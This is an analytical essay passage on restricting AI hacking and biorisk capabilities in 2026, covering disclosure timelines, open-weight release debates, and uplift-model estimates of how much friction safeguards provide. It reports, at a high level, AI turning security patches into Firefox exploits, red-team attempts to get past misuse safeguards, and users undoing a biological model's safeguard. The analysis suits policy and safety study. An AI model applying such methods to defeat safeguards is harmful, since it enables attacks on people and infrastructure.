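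Flaws in shared code take even longer to fix, because many companies may have to prepare fixes before anyone can safely announce the problem. PHP2Shell, one of the best-known flaws of Black October, needed this kind of coordination. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris compares it to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the internet's address system, and expects many more such cases as people use AI tools to examine the same foundational code.

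Waiting is also risky because someone else may find the flaw first. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them, so others were evidently finding the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore shortens the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change, which takes effect in 2027, to AI making rediscovery more likely. The shorter deadline is reasonable if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. Otherwise, it gives overworked maintainers as little as a third of the time they had before unpatched flaws become public.

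### The gap between a fix and its delivery

A patch protects people only once they have installed it. Until then it can do harm, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole research project cost more than $100,000. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

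Almost any criminal could afford $1,000 per version, at least once someone has done the expensive preparation. The low price also means that faster patching can create more openings for attack unless the patches are delivered faster too. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They want developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. That is easier for a company that controls its own code than for an open-source project that works in public.

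### Lambert's claim that an open Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the fears behind Glasswing had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had by then reached the level of hacking ability people had worried about, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He also said that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

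After the disclosures of late October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, that he largely stands by his earlier claim but is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and that he should have defined it. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which is happening, and public infrastructure going down, which he had not seen.

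Critics replied that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster, so Lambert was refuting a claim nobody had made. Lambert answered by quoting two statements from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic's announcement had said the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Wiblin's statement supports Lambert's account, but Anthropic's is more cautious, and a year of emergency patching might be enough to make it true.

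The events of October do not settle the argument, partly because "Black October" has more than one meaning. Lambert uses it mainly for the burst of disclosed flaws, while The Daily Dot uses it for a wave of reported incidents in *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026). More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. Kovacs reports in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026) that Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws that month, at least one of which attackers had already used. In *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* (2026), Between The Hacks accepts that some of the month's flaws were dangerous but objects to treating every critical one as an emergency.

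VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. That low rate seems to favour Lambert, but a successful head start would also produce it, since flaws that defenders find and patch first are less useful to attackers. The figure also excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet published.

### Why 2026 cannot show what an early release would have done

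Lambert's main evidence is that little happened in the weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. By then, large software companies had spent five months using a stronger model to fix their products. An open release in April would have come before those fixes. A month is also a short time to judge by, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover break-ins long after they happen.

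Supporters of Glasswing face the same difficulty. They can point to the absence of a catastrophe, but there might have been none anyway. Outsiders can verify a few hundred repairs, and the rest of the case for Glasswing depends on fixes that only the partners can see. An open release in April would also have given every maintainer and security researcher access to the model, not just 50 organisations. Their extra repairs might have offset some of the extra attacks, though events in the following months suggest that finding more flaws would not by itself have led to many more patches.

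Researchers could test part of the question by running GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of the same programs and counting the serious flaws it finds only in the April versions. They could repeat the comparison on an earlier pair of versions to account for routine maintenance. This would show how many serious flaws defenders had fixed before the open-weight model arrived, but not how many of those flaws attackers would have used.

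Until somebody does this, the evidence from 2026 is not enough to establish that restricting Mythos Preview prevented a disaster or that releasing it would have been harmless.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

Anthropic's classifiers stop users without an exemption from using Claude to prove that a flaw can be exploited. Maintainers who receive hundreds of unchecked reports need this proof to tell real flaws from false alarms. A volunteer might therefore receive a report written by one Claude model and find that another refuses to help confirm it. Applying for an exemption adds to the work of people who are already behind.

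Even approved users could lose access suddenly, as they did when the June export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An organisation that had built its security work around one company's restricted model had no equivalent to replace it.

Glasswing had open-source partners, and Anthropic sent reports to hundreds of other open-source projects. Most of those other projects got a list of flaws without the tool that had found them. This left them poorly placed to repair their software, since a model that can find a flaw may also be able to draft and test a fix. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3 alongside a scanning service called OpenVuln. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that the model had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. GLM-5.3 made attacks easier, but it may also have been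 the first model of its kind that maintainers outside Anthropic's programme could run themselves.

Restricted access also favours large firms because the initial partners could secure their products months before smaller competitors could, and could tell customers so. Some of this advantage comes from having more staff and would have existed under an open release too. The rest comes from Anthropic's choice of partners. That choice is easier to defend when fixing a partner's software protects the many people who depend on it than when the benefit stays inside the partner's own systems.

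These drawbacks lend some support to Saxe's argument that withholding capabilities hurts defenders more than attackers, but they do not prove it, because nobody has measured how much legitimate work the controls prevented.

### The case for adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described this kind of window before Glasswing existed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation permanently. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, so governments can hope to keep track of the few organisations that do it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. More and more people can build or run, for example, a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, so a ban has to become more intrusive every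 year while achieving less.

Toner takes the argument further than many supporters of open models do, because the danger remains. She calls the time available for preparation an "adaptation buffer" and wants the whole of society to use it, not just software companies. Preparation can include AI tools for defence, training for the people who run critical infrastructure, plans for recovering from attacks, screening of DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment.

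Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability, or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner supports some restrictions, including keeping frontier models private for a time, because they delay the spread. Earlier forecasting could matter more. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, and a warning a year before its release would have more than tripled that.

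Five months may be too short for most of what Toner recommends. Retraining the staff of a country's water and power companies takes years. Even in software, where a repair can be a few lines of code, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when the buffer ended. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may prove too short or the adaptation too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much more dangerous. She would not be optimistic if several threats arrived together. She claims only that using the buffer well is a better aim than trying to make it permanent.

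People who favour stricter controls could reply that this depends on the threat. When an attack would do limited damage, society can learn from the first few attacks. An engineered pandemic might leave no chance to learn, and a universal flu vaccine will not be ready within one product cycle. Even a burdensome restriction that some people evade might then be worth keeping for as long as it works. But Toner's argument about falling costs implies that such a restriction will eventually fail.

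### The case for resilience over restriction

Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the idea of marginal risk, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They argue that restriction relies on a single barrier, which a cheaper way of training models could suddenly defeat, and that the damage will be worse if a country has neglected its other defences in the meantime.

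They also worry about what enforcement would require. Open-weight models follow closed ones by months, so a government that seriously wanted to stop the spread would have to control which models people publish, and then perhaps what research they share. Such measures act on expected harm, burden companies instead of attackers, and often bypass the legislature. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

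Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent for resilience is automated flaw-finding. For years, free programs have found bugs on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same programs as attackers and knew their own systems better, so the programs ended up strengthening security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers at one point took down major websites. They also accept that restricting models may help in the short run. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have no comparable help.

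The precedent is weaker than it looks, because earlier tools found places where a program failed, but a skilled person still had to turn the failure into an attack. GLM-5.3 can do both. It could therefore help attackers who previously lacked the skill to exploit the bugs, while the hospital still needs staff to install the patch. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that attackers can use a new capability without the slow organisational change that legitimate users have to go through.

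Derek Thompson, the journalist whose essay prompted theirs, argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, in many fields at once, and that this justifies extraordinary action by governments. Institutions can't prepare specifically for a threat that nobody has identified. Resilience is a partial answer, because backups, disease monitoring and fast software updates help against many threats, including unexpected ones, but only if they are in place beforehand.

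The objection Kapoor and Narayanan take most seriously is that governments are bad at building resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US record so far as underwhelming. Restricting a handful of companies is quicker and politically easier. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is hard to dispute but will take longer than five months. In the short run, their position is closer to Toner's than the camps' labels suggest, because both accept a temporary restriction and need somebody to pay for the repairs while it lasts.

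## Estimating how much protection friction gives

Whether a temporary restriction justifies the burden it puts on honest users depends on how much harm it prevents while it lasts. Nobody can count attacks that never happened, so an estimate of that harm has to combine how many people attempt an attack, how well they do with and without the restricted model, and how many give up when access gets harder.

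### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make such an estimate in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for one kind of attacker, a novice working alone with less than $30,000. They imagine a developer whose AI model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer must make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The core of the argument is a calculation called the uplift model, where uplift means the expected harm per year that the AI adds, not the improvement in one person's chances of success.

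The developer begins with the risk in a world without its AI:

risk = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage a successful attempt does, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project. The average is over attackers, since some will spend three weeks and others a year.

The developer then repeats the calculation for the AI without safeguards. The number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience stay the same, but p(t) rises faster because attackers with good help make more progress in the same time.

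To measure the safeguards' effect, the developer pays a red team to try to get past them. The testers work through harmful requests that experts have chosen as representative of a real project, and the developer records how long each tester spends and how many useful answers they get. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts.

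These tests give E, the time that safeguards add to a project. The developer shifts the success curve by that amount:

p with safeguards (t + E) = p without safeguards (t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using the unguarded AI would have a 10% chance of success after eight weeks, and that the safeguards add six weeks. The novice now needs 14 weeks to reach a 10% chance. Someone prepared to spend 20 weeks will still reach it, but someone who loses patience after ten weeks will quit before then, with a lower chance.

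If the expected harm is 2 deaths a year without the AI, 10 with the unguarded AI and 4 with the guarded one, then by subtraction the safeguards prevent 6 deaths a year and the AI still adds 2. This calculation models friction because it assumes that safeguards prevent harm only by taking more time than some attackers will spend.

### Which inputs are measured and which are guessed

| Input | Where it comes from |
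|---|---|
| Time the safeguards add | Red-team tests, extended to longer projects by extrapolation |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate test, plus expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with the unguarded AI | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the AI |
| Chance of success without the AI | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
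| Attackers' patience | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |

The best-measured input is the time that safeguards add. How much that time matters depends on attackers' patience, which can only be guessed because no trial can measure how long a would-be terrorist would persist. Randomised trials can improve the estimates of success, though the laboratory trial in Massachusetts still left a wide range.

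Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. For example, they assume a fixed number of attempts per year, which leaves out people who try because an AI is easy to use and people who never start because they might be exposed.

Other researchers have asked language models to supply the missing judgements. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instructs a language model to act as a world-class expert at a workshop on AI-assisted cybercrime, and warns it that "Historically you have been overconfident." Filling in a table this way takes little effort, but the entries are still guesses.

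The uplift model suits projects that need many answers over weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers to do serious damage, because the safeguards then have few chances to delay the attacker.

### The ceiling set by substitutes

Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice who runs into safeguards makes the same requests in the same order but takes longer. If the safeguards added ten years, the formula would give that novice almost no chance of success, less than someone with only the internet. A real attacker would have gone back to the internet or downloaded an open-weight model long before then.

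The uplift model therefore needs the cap that the nearest substitute puts on friction. The substitute also limits how far a control can lower the chance of success. For anyone who keeps going and can use the substitute:

chance of success = the larger of (chance using the guarded AI, chance using the best substitute)

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the unguarded AI, 3% with the guarded one and 7% with an open-weight model. A developer that tested only its own safeguards would report a reduction from 10% to 3%. But the attacker would download the open-weight model, so the real reduction is from 10% to 7%. Stronger safeguards on the developer's AI would not increase that reduction, and a more capable open-weight model could eliminate it.

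People who give up at the first obstacle are an exception because they never look for a substitute. A control can prevent their entire attack, including the part they could have managed with other tools.

### Delay counts only if it outlasts the response

In physical security, designers work to a rule about alarms. An alarm stops a burglary only if the burglar still has more work to do than the guards need to arrive:

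time the attacker still needs after detection > time the response takes

If a safe takes an hour to open but the alarm sounds only when the door opens, the delay gives the guards no extra time to respond. It may still deter a burglar who has only half an hour.

Clymer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a simulation in which somebody discovers a technique that defeats all the safeguards at once. Novices still need time to use the help they can now get, so the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level. The developer has promised to fix such problems, or restrict access, within one month, so it acts in time. The one-month deadline is arbitrary and the three-month figure depends on example settings, so neither is a finding about real attackers. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if somebody could do large-scale harm within days.

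Hackers can work quickly, as they did in the ShinyHunters breach. A response that takes weeks comes too late for the first victims, though it may protect later ones. A biological project takes weeks or months of laboratory work, which gives the developer and the police more time to respond. Closing the account may not be enough by then, because the person keeps whatever they have learned.

If the attacker uses a downloaded model, the developer cannot detect the misuse, so detection depends on others, such as a hosting company or a supplier of laboratory materials.

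### What carries over from guns and chemicals

The histories of gun and precursor controls are useful for estimating how people respond to friction, but AI models differ from physical goods in ways that change how long the friction lasts. Closed and open-weight models also differ from each other.

| | Gun | Chemical precursor | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the user needs a supplier | Once in many years | For every batch | For every request | Once |
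| Can the user make copies? | Not easily | Not easily | No, but users can share accounts | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Evidence of use | Serial number, sometimes a sales record | Bulky shipments, sales records | Records of requests | None that the developer can see |
| Can the supplier cut off an existing user? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A closed model is more like a precursor than a gun because the user has to keep returning to the supplier, who can notice or refuse them each time. As with precursors in 1995, only a few suppliers sell the best product, so losing access to them can hurt even a large organisation.

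Some lessons about people also carry over from guns to AI. Waiting periods mainly affected buyers who did not want a gun enough to come back a few days later, and that effect doesn't depend on the product being physical. Connections probably matter for AI too. Teenagers without gang contacts struggled to buy guns in Chicago, and novices who don't know where to find a good open-weight model, or how to run it, are in a similar position.

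The lasting effects of some chemical controls probably do not carry over to AI. Drug producers use up their chemicals, so even those who switch to a substitute need a regular supply, which a government can then restrict. That may be why the effect of the 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine lasted at least seven years. A model's weights are never used up, so a single release can supply every attacker indefinitely, with no later shipments to seize.

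Shortages also end differently in the two cases. Drug producers had to find new suppliers or methods themselves, so further pressure from the authorities could prolong a shortage. A criminal waiting for an open-weight model doesn't have to do anything, because developers are already building one for their ordinary customers. The lag of about four to seven months for hacking is therefore a better guide than the drug record to how long a restriction will last.

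Physical controls can still help after a model is public. A biological attack needs equipment and materials as well as instructions, and governments can restrict some of the materials.

### A worked example with three attackers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer restricts a new hacking capability, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. During those six months, three kinds of attacker try to use the capability.

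| | Weakly committed | Committed but unskilled | Skilled and funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Success rate with the restricted model | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Success rate with the best tool already available | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Share who give up when blocked | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| Share who make do with the existing tool | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| Share who get the capability anyway | 5% | 30% | 70% |
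| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |

"Get the capability anyway" covers people who defeat the control and people who wait for the open-weight model. The control prevents none of their attacks, although it delays some. When someone gives up, the control prevents the whole attack. When someone makes do with the existing tool, it prevents only the difference between the two success rates:

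attacks prevented = attempts × [share who give up × success with restricted model + share who make do × difference in success]

The skilled attackers make 30 attempts in six months. The term in brackets is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the control prevents 1.2 of their attacks.

| | Successful attacks without the control | Attacks prevented | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly committed | 12 | 9.9 (83%) | $0.99 million |
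| Committed but unskilled | 6 | 2.7 (45%) | $1.35 million |
| Skilled and funded | 18 | 1.2 (7%) | $6.00 million |
| All three | 36 | 13.8 (38%) | $8.34 million (9%) |

The control prevents 38% of the attacks but only 9% of the damage, because it is most effective against the people who do the least harm. Yet 72% of the damage it prevents would have come from the skilled group, even though it stops only one in 15 of their attacks. When attackers can do this much damage, a control can be worth having even if it rarely stops them.

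The next table shows the total damage prevented across all three groups for different lags and different shares of skilled attackers who give up. The extra people who give up come from those who would have got the capability anyway.

| Lag | No skilled attackers give up | 2% give up | 10% give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.3 million | $4.2 million | $7.8 million |
| 6 months | $6.5 million | $8.3 million | $15.5 million |
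| 12 months | $13.1 million | $16.7 million | $31.1 million |

Doubling the lag doubles the benefit, and raising the share of skilled attackers who give up from 2% to 10% nearly doubles it. But if every weakly committed attacker gave up, the benefit would rise by only about $0.2 million.

The lag and the share of skilled attackers who give up both matter a great deal, but researchers know much more about the lag. Increasing the lag from four months to seven raises the benefit by 75%. Increasing the share who give up from 0% to 10% raises it by about 140%, and nobody has measured the true share, which could be above 10%. That share is therefore the bigger source of uncertainty in this example.

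How well the best available substitute works also has a large effect on the benefit. If the existing tool gave skilled attackers a 58% chance of success instead of 50%, the total benefit over six months would fall from $8.3 million to $5.0 million. Even if no skilled attacker got past the control and none of them waited, the control would prevent only 3.3 of the 18 skilled attacks, assuming that those who would otherwise have got past it or waited all used the existing tool.

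Delay can also reduce the damage from attackers who never give up, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. The example so far leaves this out. Suppose 40% of skilled attackers wait for the open-weight model and would eventually carry out 7.2 successful attacks. If defenders fixed enough flaws in those six months to make a quarter of those attacks fail, they would prevent another $9 million in damage, more than all the other prevented damage combined. A quarter may be optimistic, given how slowly maintainers patched shared software in 2026.

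The damage figures determine which group matters most. If every successful attack did the same damage, the control would prevent 38% of the total, and weakly committed attackers would account for 72% of the benefit. An epidemic is closer to this case, because how far a disease spreads need not depend on the skill of the person who released it. The calculation also leaves out the chance that police catch an attacker who is trying to get access. Such an arrest would prevent later attacks by the same person, so the control could prevent more damage than these figures show.

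### Forecasts of epidemic risk

In biology, researchers have asked experts directly how much AI and safeguards would change the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and then how that chance would change if AI had various capabilities. The median expert's answers were:

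| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts judged the protective measures in the influenza scenario, so the fall to 0.4% is measured from 1.25%, not 1.5%. The measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89% of the increase.

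The condition for the 1.5% forecast was met almost immediately. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a 1.5% risk for 2028.

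There are good reasons not to take the experts' estimates literally. The experts may have assumed that any AI able to pass the test would also greatly help in the laboratory, but the 2025 trial with novices found no significant effect on completing the core tasks. After seeing that result, the institute's later panel gave a median estimate of 0.2% for a similar outbreak. The panels and definitions differ, so the drop from 1.5% doesn't show that the same people changed their minds.

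AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* treats friction as a key factor in biological risk and argues that publicly available models with virologists' skills increase that risk "by orders of magnitude". Even one order of magnitude is a tenfold increase, twice what the median expert predicted for the same level of skill.

### Why estimates of rare attacks vary so much

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, broke the problem into smaller judgements. He considered individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic, and multiplied together estimates of:

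- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would escape being caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti's central estimate of the chance of such an epidemic was 0.15% a year without further AI help. It rose to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza and helped attackers plan. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures resemble those from the expert survey but don't independently confirm them, because Righetti worked on both studies and used forecasting data in his own.

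His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Much of the difficulty is in estimating the share of people who would try. He put it at about 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates a year, rising to 0.06 with the AI. Attacks of this kind are too rare for any record to confirm either number.

Friction changes that same input. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a control that made half of all would-be attackers give up would roughly halve the estimated risk, whatever the other numbers were. The effect would be smaller if the half who gave up were the least capable.

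Righetti's estimates also indicate what a short delay might be worth. He puts the increase in expected deaths at about 12,000 a year, worth roughly $100 billion. A control that prevented a tenth of that increase for six months would avert 600 expected deaths. This figure averages a very large chance that nothing happens with a small chance that millions die, and it depends on guesses. Still, it helps explain why people who consider a restriction imperfect and temporary may want it for biology.

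### Separating AI safeguards from DNA screening

The forecast of 0.4% assumes three measures at once, and only two of them are controls on AI:

- Frontier models must be closed.
- Developers must use safeguards that resist attempts to get past them.
- In major economies, companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids must screen customers and suspicious orders.

Screening DNA orders controls a physical product and can work even if the attacker has unlimited help from AI. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore treats AI safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two separate choke points. It also describes weaknesses in both. After one specialised biological model was released, users undid a safeguard, and screening that checks orders against a list of known dangers may miss future ones.

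The study's published summaries give no figure for the AI controls alone, and subtraction can't supply one because each measure's contribution depends on how much risk the other leaves. Suppose each removes a fixed share of the added risk and the two act independently. If they were equally effective, each would have to remove about 68% of the added risk to produce the combined forecast. AI controls alone would then lower the risk from 1.25% to about 0.6%. If screening alone removed 80%, AI controls would need to remove only about 47%, and alone would lower the risk to about 0.8%. Both splits fit the experts' forecast equally well.

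The requirement that frontier models be closed matters even more for estimating how much protection friction gives, because it leaves a person who can't get past the safeguards with no equivalent model to download. No single developer can ensure this while others publish their weights.

This is one reason the forecast is more optimistic than the worked example. The experts' bundle of measures cuts the total risk by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%, while the hypothetical control in the example stopped 45% of attacks by committed but unskilled people. The example had no physical screening, and the attackers could use an existing tool or wait for a new one. The forecast is evidence that experts expect strong, coordinated measures to work against novices, but it is weak evidence of how much one company can reduce risk by protecting its own model.

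### What the Belfer Center predicts

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and try to explain how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove false.

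In an interview about the work, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), co-author Stephen Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the danger to come mainly from biological, chemical or cyber attacks, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. He predicts a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

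The substitute ceiling implies that an attacker who can choose between models is unlikely to use the one with the strongest safeguards. Adding safeguards to the best-protected closed model would therefore do little to prevent an attack, unless that model offered something the alternatives did not. Strengthening safeguards on the worst-protected closed model would help more, until attackers found an open-weight model good enough to replace that model.

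Casper's prediction about models is hard to test. It rules out only attacks that use closed models with good safeguards, and after an attack with a closed model, people will be inclined to call its safeguards poor because they failed. A fair test would require someone to rate the main models' safeguards before any attack. An attack that then used a highly rated closed model would count against the prediction.

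Even a correct prediction would not reveal how many attacks the stronger safeguards had prevented. The prison surveys on guns have the same limitation.

Casper's damage threshold also shows a limit of the worked example, which assumes that every successful attack by skilled people does $5 million in damage. If one in 200 did $1 billion instead, the average damage would double, and so would the value of stopping a skilled attack. Nobody has enough data to say whether the real share is one in 200 or one in 20,000.
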